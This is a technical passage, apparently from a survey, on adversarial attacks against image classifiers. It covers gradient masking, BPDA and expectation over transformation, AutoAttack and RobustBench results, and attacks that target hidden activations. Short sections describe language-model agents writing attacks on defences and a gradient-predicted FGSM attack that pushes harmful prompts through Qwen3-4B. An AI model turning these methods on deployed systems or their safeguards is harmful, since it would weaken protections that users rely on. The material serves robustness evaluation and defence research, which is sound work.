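In defensive distillation, the designer trains one network at a high temperature, such as 100, then trains a second network of the same design, at the same temperature, to reproduce the first one's probabilities. The designer sets the temperature back to 1 before using the second network. Papernot and colleagues hoped that the softer labels would make the network less sensitive to small changes in its input. On handwritten digits, their attack's success rate fell from about 95 per cent to under 0.5 per cent. They also reported that distillation shrank the gradients the attack relied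 on by a factor of about 10³⁰.

The shrinkage comes from the change in temperature. At a temperature of 100, a network needs logits of 200, 100 and 0 to produce the probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which logits of 2, 1 and 0 would produce at a temperature of 1. Training therefore makes the logits about a hundred times larger. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 100 between the top two logits saturates the softmax, and the gradient nearly vanishes.

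Carlini and Wagner attacked distilled networks using an objective based on the gap between two logits, which bypasses the softmax, and succeeded on every image they tried. The older L-BFGS attack worked again once they divided the logits by the temperature, so it had failed only because of the logits' scale. When they trained networks at a range of temperatures, higher temperatures did not increase the size of the change an attacker needed.

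### Repairing the gradient

When a step in the network has no useful derivative, the attacker can run the real step in the forward pass and pretend in the backward pass that it was a smooth one. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If the defence applies a step $g$ and passes the result to a classifier with loss $L$, and $g(x)$ is close to $x$, the simplest stand-in is a function that returns its input unchanged:

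$$\nabla_x L(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u L(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

In the rounding example, the attacker computes a slope of 3 at the rounded value, which shows that darkening the pixel lowers the score. Several small steps then bring the pixel below 0.375, where the rounded value drops. The same stand-in works for many defences that clean an image before classifying it, because the cleaned image resembles the original.

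When a step has no obvious stand-in, the attacker can train one. Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, attacked a system that detects defects in photographs of manufactured goods. The system compares the features of each patch with stored features from a few faultless examples, and the distance to the nearest match is the patch's defect score. The nearest match keeps changing as the image changes, which makes the gradient too noisy to follow. Khan and Krawczyk therefore trained a small three-layer network to predict the distance and ran PGD through it. At a budget of 8/255, twenty steps were enough to reverse the system's ranking of normal and defective images. The substitute only has to supply directions for changing the image, because the attacker can check the result on the real system.

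For a randomised defence, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws of the randomness $r$, a method known as expectation over transformation:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f_{r_k}(x), y)$$

Averaging 20 independent draws cuts the random error in the gradient by a factor of about 4.5, the square root of 20. The attacker also needs several draws to check that the network reliably misclassifies the image.

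Evaluators still get both repairs wrong when they test diffusion purification. This defence adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model over many steps, so it is both random and very deep. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews a 2025 study by Kassis and colleagues, who found that earlier tests had used faulty gradients and too few random draws. When they corrected both errors, the apparent robustness collapsed, even when the defence took a majority vote over several runs.

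Masking can also arise without any special component. Talluri cites evidence of it in TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs for clean and altered images. Masking appears in TRADES only with some settings, such as particular batch sizes and learning rates.

### Broken defences and warning signs

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference whose designers claimed without proof that they resisted white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. Their new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, one of them by Mądry and colleagues.

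The usual lesson was that designers should test a defence with adaptive attacks, which are built to beat that particular defence. Two years later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) tested thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke them all, though most had come with an adaptive evaluation. The designers had usually known to use adaptive attacks, but their attacks were too weak or targeted the wrong part of the defence.

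Athalye and colleagues list results that should make a reader suspect masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- An attack that doesn't use the network's gradients succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- Random changes within the budget fool the network where a gradient attack fails.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.
- An attack with no effective limit still fails on some images, as happened to the cross-entropy attack on the election classifier.

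Each of these signs would be impossible, or very unlikely, if the gradient attack were finding changes close to the worst possible. Their absence is much weaker evidence that the attack is strong, since a moderately weak attack can overstate robustness by several percentage points without producing any of them.

Carlini and colleagues published a fuller checklist in 2019. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises the checklist's advice, which includes using adaptive attacks and several different kinds of attack, and verifying that each has converged.

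Convergence has a simple numerical test under an L-infinity budget. With $\delta$ as the current change and $g$ as the gradient there, the evaluator computes

$$c = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| - \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

The value $c$ is how much more the loss could rise within the budget if the loss were linear from the current point. Before the attack starts, $c$ is the predicted rise for an FGSM step. It falls to zero once every pixel has moved as far as the budget allows in the direction of its gradient. But $c$ is also zero when the gradient has vanished, so the evaluator also needs to check that the loss has risen.

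Talluri's testing software uses this quantity, called the first-order stationarity condition, to screen networks for masking before running attacks that require a lot of computation. Talluri reports that 92 per cent of the configurations the software flagged did have masked gradients, but this figure does not measure how many masked networks the software missed.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein argue that guidelines are not enough, because even papers that try to follow them often produce poor evaluations. They therefore built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with nothing for the evaluator to tune. Two of them use Auto-PGD, the version of PGD that sets its own step size.

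Ordinary PGD keeps one step size throughout. Croce and Hein found that its loss levels off after a few iterations for all but the smallest steps, so running many iterations doesn't make a test strong. Auto-PGD starts with a step of twice the budget, which lets it cross the whole permitted range, and halves the step when progress slows. It also uses momentum, so each move combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move.

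At fixed checkpoints, the attack decides whether to halve its step size. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 iterations, so the attack explores longest at the start. The step size is halved if fewer than three quarters of the iterations since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Between iterations 22 and 41, for instance, at least 15 of the 19 must raise it. The step size is also halved if it was not halved at the previous checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since then. After each halving, the search resumes from the best image found so far. At a budget of 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255 and falls to 2/255 after three halvings.

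In Croce and Hein's tests with cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of 43 defended networks. Most of the exceptions had masked gradients, and the largest fixed step worked best on these.

AutoAttack runs these four attacks on each image:

- Auto-PGD raising the cross-entropy loss, in one run of 100 iterations.
- Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, run once for each of nine wrong classes.
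- The targeted version of FAB, also run for nine classes.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and sends the network up to 5,000 trial images.

Square Attack picks a random square region of the image, changes the pixels in it by as much as the budget allows, and keeps the change if the network's scores move towards an error. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. The attack is usually weaker than a good gradient attack, but gradient masking can't stop it because it needs only the network's outputs.

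An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that four defended networks classified correctly under each attack, at a budget of about 8/255. The last column gives the figure each network's designers reported.

| Defence | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted | FAB | Square | All four | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
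| Mądry and colleagues | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Wang and Zhang | 59.1 | 33.6 | 31.2 | 64.2 | 29.4 | 58.6 |
| Chan and colleagues | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 | 15.5 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

On Mądry and colleagues' network, the three gradient attacks gave nearly the same result and Square Attack was weaker, as expected when gradients are informative. Xiao and colleagues' network keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so its output jumps as the input changes. FAB fooled it on none of the images it had classified correctly, while Square Attack did far better than any gradient attack. On Wang and Zhang's network, the four attacks together lowered accuracy further than any one of them alone, because they succeeded on different images.

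On 48 of 49 defended networks without randomness, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported. The difference was more than 10 points on 13 networks and more than 30 on eight of those. On the other network, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the designers' figure, obtained with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each.

Croce and Hein also tested nine networks with random components, averaging 20 gradients at each step. They left out FAB because it stops too close to the boundary for a randomised network. For all nine, robust accuracy was lower than reported, and for seven it was more than 10 points lower.

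Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, since other attacks can lower accuracy further. AutoAttack left Xiao and colleagues' network with 18.5 per cent accuracy, but 30 restarts of Square Attack and one of Auto-PGD later reduced this to 7.4 per cent. On another network with the same defence, Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive attack reduced accuracy to 0.16 per cent. AutoAttack's four component attacks also work from the network's outputs, and none has a goal defined on its hidden activations.

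### What the best networks achieve

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues started in 2020, tests every entry with AutoAttack. It also lists the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure that any attack has produced. It accepts only networks that have usable gradients, contain no randomness and don't run an optimisation loop when they classify. These conditions rule out the main sources of masking, so a standard test is more likely to be accurate.

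As of April 2026, the top RobustBench entry for CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 correctly classified 93.68 per cent of clean images and 73.71 per cent of attacked ones. Mądry and colleagues' network correctly classified 44.04 per cent of attacked images. The leading network is very large, and its designers added 300 million synthetic images to the training data. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the top RobustBench entry correctly classified 42.66 per cent of attacked images. That figure came from MALT, an attack that ranks target classes, and was 0.01 points lower than AutoAttack's.

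A higher AutoAttack figure does not always mean a more robust network. MeanSparse, an operation that developers can add to a trained network, replaces activations close to their average with the average itself. This removes small variations and gives those activations a slope of zero. MeanSparse raised the leading CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28 per cent, but an attack that used a smooth function in the backward pass lowered it to 73.10, slightly below that of the unmodified network. The same happened with another CIFAR-10 network and one for CIFAR-100. The modified networks faced an extra attack, so these figures don't prove that the operation does harm, but the apparent gains were due to masking.

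A 2025 result is higher than the leaderboard's top entry but is not listed there. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained a transformer, a network that relates all parts of an image to one another, partly on 50 million generated images. After 10,000 passes through the data, it correctly classified 95.76 per cent of clean images and 74.97 per cent of attacked ones. They tested it only with AutoAttack.

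On ImageNet, researchers use a smaller budget, usually 4/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best of the 30 ImageNet networks on RobustBench reaches 62.12 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists a Swin-L transformer with 79.7 per cent accuracy on clean images and 62.3 per cent under AutoAttack. That test used 1,000 images, which gives a margin of error of about three points, so the two results are effectively equal. Neither is necessarily the best published result, because some researchers train on a larger scale and don't submit their networks. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) attributes much of the recent progress to larger networks and more training images.

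Robust networks are still less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel compared the leaderboard's networks with ordinarily trained ones. Where the architectures matched exactly, the robust networks were on average 7.9 points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images and 8.5 points less on clean ImageNet images. The ten most robust networks on each list were more accurate than average, but they still trailed the best ordinary network of any design by 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.1 on ImageNet. Part of the 13.1-point gap comes from differences in architecture and training data.

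All these figures apply to one norm and one budget. Talluri cites a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack for each network, accuracy fell below random guessing.

Reznik and colleagues looked at a different limit of robustness. They used a search without gradients, so that masking could not interfere, to generate 1,008 images on which two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people which network was right. Each network agreed with people about half the time, as expected when one of the two had to be wrong on every image. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. A network can therefore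 resist small changes to photographs and still separate two classes differently from people.

### AI agents that write attacks

Adaptive attacks need an expert to study each defence, so no leaderboard can apply them routinely. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can do this work unaided. An agent must write an attack that breaks a given image defence. Grading is easy because it only requires measuring the network's accuracy on the images the attack produces.

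According to Talluri, the best agent broke 75 per cent of the defences written as exercises but only 13 per cent of those in researchers' own code. With a stronger language model, success fell to 54 per cent on the exercises but rose to 21 per cent on the researchers' code, so success on exercises is a poor guide to success on real defences. Talluri attributes the lower success on research code to its complicated libraries and mismatched software versions. These results date from early 2025, and language models have become much better at programming since, so current agents would probably break more defences.

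### Does reinforcement learning defeat gradient attacks?

Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, report that changing the training method makes a classifier much harder to attack. Their network picks a class at random, with odds partly set by its own probabilities, and receives a reward of 1 if the class is correct. Training updates the network only after a correct pick, and the update is the same one ordinary cross-entropy training would make. The method is therefore close to ordinary training that skips some images at random, although it ran for 2,000 passes through the data instead of 100.

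Under PGD with an L2 budget of 7, a six-layer network trained this way classified 55.8 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 5.0 per cent for an ordinary network. That budget is 14 times the usual 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and is large enough to change every number in the image by 32/255. Raising the budget from 0.5 to 7 lowered the new network's accuracy only from 71.2 to 55.8 per cent, and such a small drop is one of the warning signs of masking.

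Zou and colleagues' other measurements show that the 55.8 per cent can't be the network's real robust accuracy. If all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image change by 16/255, the change has an L2 size of 16/255 × √3,072, or about 3.48. Every change within an L-infinity budget of 16/255 is therefore also within an L2 budget of 7. PGD with that L-infinity budget left the same kind of network with 4.2 per cent accuracy, so its robust accuracy at the L2 budget can be no higher than about 4 per cent. This means that more than nine tenths of the images that withstood the L2 attack could have been misclassified with a change within its budget.

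Several other results point to masking. Adversarial examples made on the ordinary network reduced the new network's accuracy to 8.3 per cent, while those made with the new network's own gradients left it at 48.8 per cent. Under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, the new network scored 16.7 per cent and the ordinary one 15.4. Under Square Attack, the new network scored 12.0 per cent and the ordinary one 11.6.

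The L2 attack was also weak against ordinary networks. A standard ResNet-18 with no defence kept 46.1 per cent accuracy at the budget of 7, and a pretrained one kept 67.6 per cent, more than its counterpart trained with rewards. These results are more likely due to a failing attack than to the architecture, which Zou and colleagues credit with some robustness, since Carlini and Wagner had fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network with an average L2 change of 0.17.

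Zou and colleagues found that successive gradients during the attack had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 in the ordinary network and about −0.2 in the new one, so the attack on the new network kept partly reversing direction. They acknowledge that adversarial examples remain and that the training only makes them harder to find. They were harder to find only for L2 PGD. L-infinity PGD and Auto-PGD, which also follow gradients, found them easily.

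Their combination of reward training with adversarial training has better support. It scored 36.3 per cent under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, against 24.9 per cent for ordinary adversarial training, and 32.4 per cent against 19.6 per cent under Square Attack. Masking alone would not explain the advantage under Square Attack. But both versions used one-step FGSM for adversarial training, with a budget of only 3/255, and on CIFAR-100 the ordinary version did slightly better under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Zou and colleagues did not try an attack designed for networks trained with rewards.

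## How an attack on internal states is written

An attacker can turn PGD into an attack on hidden activations by changing its objective so that the backward pass starts from those activations instead of the classifier's output. The budget, the signed steps and the projection stay the same.

Write $h_0$ for the input and $D_k$ for the table of derivatives of layer $k$'s activations with respect to those of the layer before it. For a network with $n$ layers, the chain rule gives these input gradients for a loss $L$ at the output and a goal $J$ at hidden layer $l$:

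$$\text{output:}\quad \nabla_x L = D_1^\top \cdots D_l^\top\, D_{l+1}^\top \cdots D_n^\top\, \nabla_z L$$

$$\text{hidden layer } l\text{:}\quad \nabla_x J = D_1^\top \cdots D_l^\top\, \nabla_{h_l} J$$

Each line, read from right to left, lists the steps of the backward pass. The output gradient starts at the logits and passes through every layer. The hidden-layer gradient starts at layer $l$ and passes only through layers $l$ to 1. The two calculations are identical from layer $l$ down, so a state-level attack replaces the gradient that would have reached layer $l$ from above with a vector the attacker chooses.

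A saturated softmax can't stop an attack on a hidden layer, because the gradient never passes through the softmax. Rounding the pixels can still stop it, because the rounding happens before every hidden layer. Reaching a goal at layer $l$ doesn't guarantee a wrong label, so the attacker has to run the rest of the network forward to check the predicted label.

### Matching a guide image

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, first posted in 2015, moved a source picture's activations towards those of a guide picture:

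$$\min_{x'}\; \|h_l(x') - h_l(x_{\text{guide}})\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Suppose three hidden units have activations of 4, 1 and 0 for the source and 1, 1 and 3 for the guide. The squared distance is 18, and reducing it means lowering the first activation and raising the third, with equal weight on each, while keeping the second at 1.

They solved the problem with box-constrained L-BFGS, as Szegedy and colleagues had, mostly at a budget of 10/255. Their main network was CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, and their main target was FC7, its last hidden layer before the class scores. On 100 random pairs of pictures, no altered picture kept the source's label, and 95 per cent took the guide's label. On other networks, 97 to 100 per cent took the guide's label.

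The attack moved the activations a long way. In CaffeNet, the altered picture and the guide shared all three nearest neighbours among training images of the guide's class in 71 per cent of pairs, and at least two in 95 per cent. Sabour and colleagues also fitted a Gaussian distribution to the activations of natural pictures near the guide, and the altered pictures' activations fell well within it. Activations from Szegedy and colleagues' label attack were a poor match for a Gaussian fitted to their own nearest neighbours.

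The label attack also preserved more of the source's activation pattern. Of the FC7 units active for either the source or the altered picture, 39 per cent were active for both after the label attack, and 12 per cent after matching. In the first convolutional layer, the figures were 94 and 78 per cent. Part of this gap may come from the size of the change, because the label attack minimises the change needed to succeed, while matching can alter the picture up to a set limit.

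To test the linear explanation of adversarial examples, they replaced the network with its linear approximation at the source picture and solved the matching problem for that approximation. The distance between the resulting pictures and the guide never fell below 80 per cent of the original distance. With the real network and the larger budgets they tried, it fell to half or less, even at the second convolutional layer.

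They then repeated the attack on networks with random, untrained weights. The table shows how much of the original distance to the guide remained at a budget of 10/255. "Orthonormal" weights are random weights at right angles to one another and scaled to equal length.

| Layer | Number of activations | Trained | Random, orthonormal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second convolution | 186,624 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
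| Second normalisation | 43,264 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| FC7 | 4,096 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

The attack matched activations almost as well in an untrained network as in a trained one. So close matching at FC7 isn't by itself a sign that training went wrong, and Sabour and colleagues suggest that the architecture may be responsible. The small number of activations at FC7 (4,096, against 154,587 pixel values the attacker can change) may not explain the close match, because the attack got closer at the third convolutional layer than at the smaller normalisation layer before it.

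Matching sometimes failed. With handwritten digits and other small pictures, the researchers often had to raise the budget until traces of the guide became visible. Matching also worked poorly at FC7 in a CaffeNet retrained to recognise photographic styles, although matching the same network's class scores worked. They suspect that retraining had made distances at FC7 less meaningful.

L-BFGS takes a lot of computation. In *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues replaced it with ten signed steps with momentum. Each step is a tenth of the budget, so the total can't exceed the budget. They minimised the distance, where Sabour and colleagues minimised its square. This makes no difference with signed steps, because the two gradients point the same way.

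The attacker also has to choose a guide picture. For each source picture, Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues chose a target class at random, then used the picture of that class whose activations were farthest from the source's. They searched a library of 100 pictures per class for CIFAR-10 and 20 per class for ImageNet. Whichever guide the attacker chooses, the attack moves the source's activations toward that picture's peculiarities as well as the features it shares with its class. In a convolutional layer, those peculiarities include the position of each object, because each activation corresponds to a location in the picture.

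### Modelling a class inside the network

A classifier trained on the hidden layer can stand in for the single guide. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, kept the main network fixed, passed the ImageNet training pictures through it as far as layer $l$, and trained a small network to estimate from the activations the probability $p_t$ that a picture belongs to class $t$. Each small network has two hidden layers of 200 units and covers one class at one layer. The attacker joins it to the truncated main network and raises its output:

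$$\max_{\delta}\; p_t\big(h_l(x+\delta)\big) + \eta\,\frac{\|h_l(x+\delta)-h_l(x)\|_2}{\|h_l(x)\|_2}$$

The backward pass starts at the small network's output, enters the main network at layer $l$ and continues to the pixels. The second term rewards distance from the original activations. Another version subtracts the probability of the source class, which requires a second small classifier.

Inkawhich and colleagues set η to one millionth, and the term still made the attack stronger, probably because of how they compute the steps. In practice they minimise $-\log p_t$, whose gradient shrinks as the small classifier's $p_t$ approaches 1. They rescale the gradient at each step to the same total size before adding it to the momentum, and then use only the signs. Once the gradient of $-\log p_t$ has nearly vanished, even a tiny gradient from the η term can move every pixel by a full step.

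The method needs a separate classifier for each combination of layer and class. With ten classes and the 14 layers they examined in DenseNet-121, that is 140 classifiers. They trained classifiers for all 1,000 ImageNet classes at only one layer in each of two networks.

Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack*, extended the goal to several layers and added the ordinary targeted loss. With $R_l$ for the whole expression above at layer $l$, the attacker solves

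$$\max_{\delta}\; \sum_{l} \lambda_l\, R_l(x+\delta) \;-\; \gamma\, L(x+\delta,\, t)$$

The attack gives every hidden layer the same weight λ. It also includes the loss on the network's output, because the small classifiers at the best single layer often disagreed with that output, so a picture could look like class $t$ at that layer without receiving the label $t$. The objective is therefore partly an output objective, and its gradient passes through all the layers.

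### Moving away from the original activations

An attacker who will accept any error needs neither a guide nor a target class. The simplest untargeted goal keeps only the distance term, and moves the activations as far as possible from their original values. It has an odd defect at the start. The gradient of the squared distance is

$$\nabla_\delta \|h_l(x+\delta)-h_l(x)\|_2^2 = 2\,J^\top\big(h_l(x+\delta)-h_l(x)\big)$$

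where $J = D_l \cdots D_1$ is the table of derivatives of the layer's activations with respect to the pixels, taken at the current image. At the unaltered image the difference in brackets is zero, so the gradient is zero and the attack never takes its first step. The plain distance, without the square, has no defined gradient there at all. Cross-entropy has no such problem, because an unaltered image is rarely at a minimum of the loss.

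The remedy is to start PGD from a random point within the budget. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) uses adversarial training in which the attack starts from a random point for 80 per cent of the training batches and from the clean image for the rest. This mixture is harmless when the attack's goal is a loss at the output, but with a distance goal every clean start would fail.

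The random start also influences which perturbation the attack finds. Close to the original image, the difference in activations is roughly $J\delta$, so the gradient is roughly $2J^\top J\delta$. Repeated gradient steps therefore favour the directions that the first $l$ layers stretch most, whether or not they affect the label. At this distance, $\delta$ and $-\delta$ change the activations by about the same amount, so the starting point determines which of the two the attack moves toward.

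Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, short for feature disruptive attack, avoid the problem by sorting the activations into strong and weak ones. At each position in a layer, they take the average activation of the unaltered picture and call the units above it strong. The attack then suppresses the strong units and raises the weak ones:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \sum_{l} \Big[ \log \big\|h_l^{\text{weak}}(x+\delta)\big\|_2 - \log \big\|h_l^{\text{strong}}(x+\delta)\big\|_2 \Big]$$

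The sum includes every layer that applies a nonlinear function. Units are sorted by their activations on the original picture, and the sorting stays fixed during the attack. For the three units with activations of 4, 1 and 0, the average is 1.67, so only the first is strong. The objective starts at log 1 − log 4, or −1.39. If the attack changes the activations to 2, 2 and 1, the objective rises to log 2.24 − log 2, or 0.11.

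At the unaltered picture, the slope is −0.25 for the first unit and 1 for the second, so the attack can start from that picture. The slope for the third unit is zero because the slope of the logarithm of a norm is proportional to the activation, and this unit is completely off. The slope for such a unit stays zero until changes elsewhere switch it on.

Ganeshan and colleagues treat strong activations as supporting the network's answer, though they acknowledge that this is an approximation because some strong units may be unrelated to it. To separate strong activations from weak ones, they used the average, which worked better than the median or the average of the middle half of the values. Because the attack's objective doesn't depend on classes, they could use it unchanged against a network that redraws photographs in the style of a painting.

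### Extending an earlier attack

A distance goal rewards movement in any direction, and most directions do little to the label. Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, take the direction from an ordinary attack. They first run an output-based method such as iterative FGSM to get an altered image $x'$, and record how it changed the activations at layer $l$. They then start again from the original image and look for a new image $x''$ that goes further the same way:

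$$\max_{x''}\; \big(h_l(x'')-h_l(x)\big) \cdot \big(h_l(x')-h_l(x)\big)$$

Suppose the first attack moved the three units from (4, 1, 0) to (3, 1, 1), a change of (−1, 0, 1). A new change of (−3, 0, 3) scores 6. A change of (−1, 5, 1) is longer but scores only 2, because most of it is perpendicular to the first change. The gradient of the score with respect to the activations is always (−1, 0, 1), so the attack has a direction even at the unaltered image.

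Huang and colleagues work at a hidden layer because the budget limits the change to the pixels but not the change to the activations. Once a first attack has used its whole L-infinity budget, it can't make the pixel change any larger, but a different pixel change within the same budget may have a larger effect at layer $l$. They were aiming for transfer attacks, where the resulting image has to fool a different network.

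A more flexible version scores the length of the new change and its angle to the old one separately, with α setting their relative weight. It did better when carefully tuned, but the best α differed from network to network. The angle is undefined when the new change is zero, so this version has the same problem at the unaltered image that a distance goal has.

### Choosing the layer and weighing the units

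A state-level attack can compute its loss at any layer, not just the output, and the choice of layer strongly affects the result. In the class-modelling experiments of Inkawhich and colleagues, attacks on very early layers made the activations there look like the target class, but the resemblance faded in deeper layers. Attacks on very late layers are close to ordinary output attacks, and an attack that matches the logits is an output attack by definition.

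Most researchers find the layer to attack by trial. To attack several layers at once, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues added one layer at a time, up to five, each time keeping the one that improved the attack most on held-out images. Ganeshan and colleagues avoided the choice by using all the layers.

Huang and colleagues propose a rule for choosing which layer to attack that needs only the attacker's own network. They run their attack once for each candidate layer and measure, at every layer of the network, how much more it changes the activations than the first attack did. They then choose the deepest candidate for which the curve of these measurements still has a peak. For ResNet-18, a small image network, this rule gives layer 4, which worked best against other networks. The best layer depends on which network the attacker wants to fool. Against ResNet-18 itself, the attack worked better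 at layer 6, where it reduced accuracy to 2.3 per cent when built on a momentum attack, compared with 11.3 per cent at layer 4.

Units with large ranges can dominate the distance between two sets of activations. Pixels all run from 0 to 1, but one hidden unit may range from 0 to 100 and another from 0 to 1. If the first differs from the guide by 10 and the second by 1, the first contributes 99 per cent of the squared distance, though it is much closer to the guide relative to its range. Dividing by the length of the original activations, as in the class-modelling goal, puts whole layers on a common scale but doesn't correct for differences between units within a layer. The logarithms in the disruption goal have the same effect, since multiplying a layer's activations by ten raises both terms by the same amount. A small trained classifier can adjust for differences between units by learning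 a weight for each one.

Even for a single unit, changes of the same size may not be equivalent. In *Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features*, Xu, Tao and Zhang give the example of a unit whose value is usually modest. A change of 0.5 from a value of 1 moves the unit past the values it takes on a large share of the training pictures, while the same change from a value of 4, far out in the tail, moves it past hardly any.

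The exact point of measurement also matters. Measuring after a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, misses any change from one negative value to another, however large. In networks with shortcut connections, which carry activations around a block of layers, measuring only the main path misses whatever passes through the shortcut.

### Activations as a means or a limit

Some attacks use hidden activations without aiming at them. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, use them to guess the input gradient of an ordinary output score $S$. They fit a linear formula on example prompts and then take an FGSM step with the prediction:

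$$\nabla_x S \approx A\,h_l(x) + b, \qquad x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(A\,h_l(x)+b\big)$$

The predicted version of FGSM needs no backward pass, and its forward pass can stop at layer $l$. It was tested against exact FGSM on the language model Qwen3-4B, with both attacks altering the inputs as lists of numbers. Exact FGSM succeeded on 12.6 per cent of harmful test prompts and processed 5.1 prompts a second. The predicted version succeeded on 6.8 per cent and processed 60.5 a second, which gives about six times as many successes per second. Taking ten steps raised the exact attack's success rate to 35.6 per cent but lowered the predicted version's to 3.9 per cent. The attacker has to fit $A$ and $b$ again for each model, layer, goal and kind of prompt. The objective is still defined on the model's output.

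Xu, Tao and Zhang use activations as the limit. Their attack raises the cross-entropy loss, or a targeted version of it, but it replaces the pixel budget with a bound on each hidden unit. If $C_i$ gives the share of training pictures on which unit $i$ has a lower activation, the unit may move within

$$C_i^{-1}\big(C_i(h_i)-\varepsilon\big) \;\le\; h_i' \;\le\; C_i^{-1}\big(C_i(h_i)+\varepsilon\big)$$

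With ε = 0.1, a unit that starts at the 60th percentile of its usual values may end anywhere from the 50th to the 70th. The matching range of actual values is narrow where values are common and wide where they are rare, which deals with the problem of scale.

PGD keeps each pixel within its limit by resetting any that exceed it, but an attacker who controls only the input can't reset a hidden unit. Xu and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the attack's objective. If a unit has used a fraction $r$ of its allowed movement, the penalty is $10^5 r^{200}$, which is about 0.00007 at 90 per cent, 3.5 at 95 per cent and 13,400 at 99 per cent. In a test with a simpler bound, 97 per cent of the pictures altered using the penalty stayed within the bound. None did when the attack clipped the activations instead, because the network doesn't clip them when it classifies the finished picture.

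A tight bound inside the network can allow large changes to the pixels. On an adversarially trained ImageNet network, one setting of the attack pushed the correct class out of the top five predictions for 97 per cent of pictures, with an average L-infinity change of 0.22, or about 56/255. That is 14 times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, so the result can't be compared with robust accuracy measured at that budget.

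## Why a different objective can find different failures

Robey and colleagues proved that a perfect search for the lowest margin finds a label error whenever the perturbation budget allows one, so attacking hidden activations cannot find a label error that such a search would miss. For label errors on the network under attack, it can therefore only help an imperfect search. For example, it might supply a gradient when the softmax has saturated, or lead the attack away from a poor local minimum.

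The argument doesn't cover failures that leave the label unchanged. A network can give the right label with the wrong confidence, or pass corrupted activations to another program, and lowering the margin won't necessarily cause either failure.

### An example with two hidden units

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, 10x_2), \qquad \text{margin} = h_1 - 0.2$$

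The input is (0.5, 0.5) and the attacker has an L2 budget of 0.4. The margin depends only on $x_1$, so an output attack uses the whole budget to lower $x_1$. A state-level attack that moves the activations as far as possible uses it to change $x_2$, because the second unit multiplies every change in $x_2$ by ten.

| | Original | Output attack | State-level attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.9) |
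| Hidden activations | (0.5, 5) | (0.1, 5) | (0.5, 9) |
| Distance the activations move | 0 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Margin | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Label | correct | wrong | correct |

(Lowering $x_2$ to 0.1 would move the activations equally far in the other direction.)

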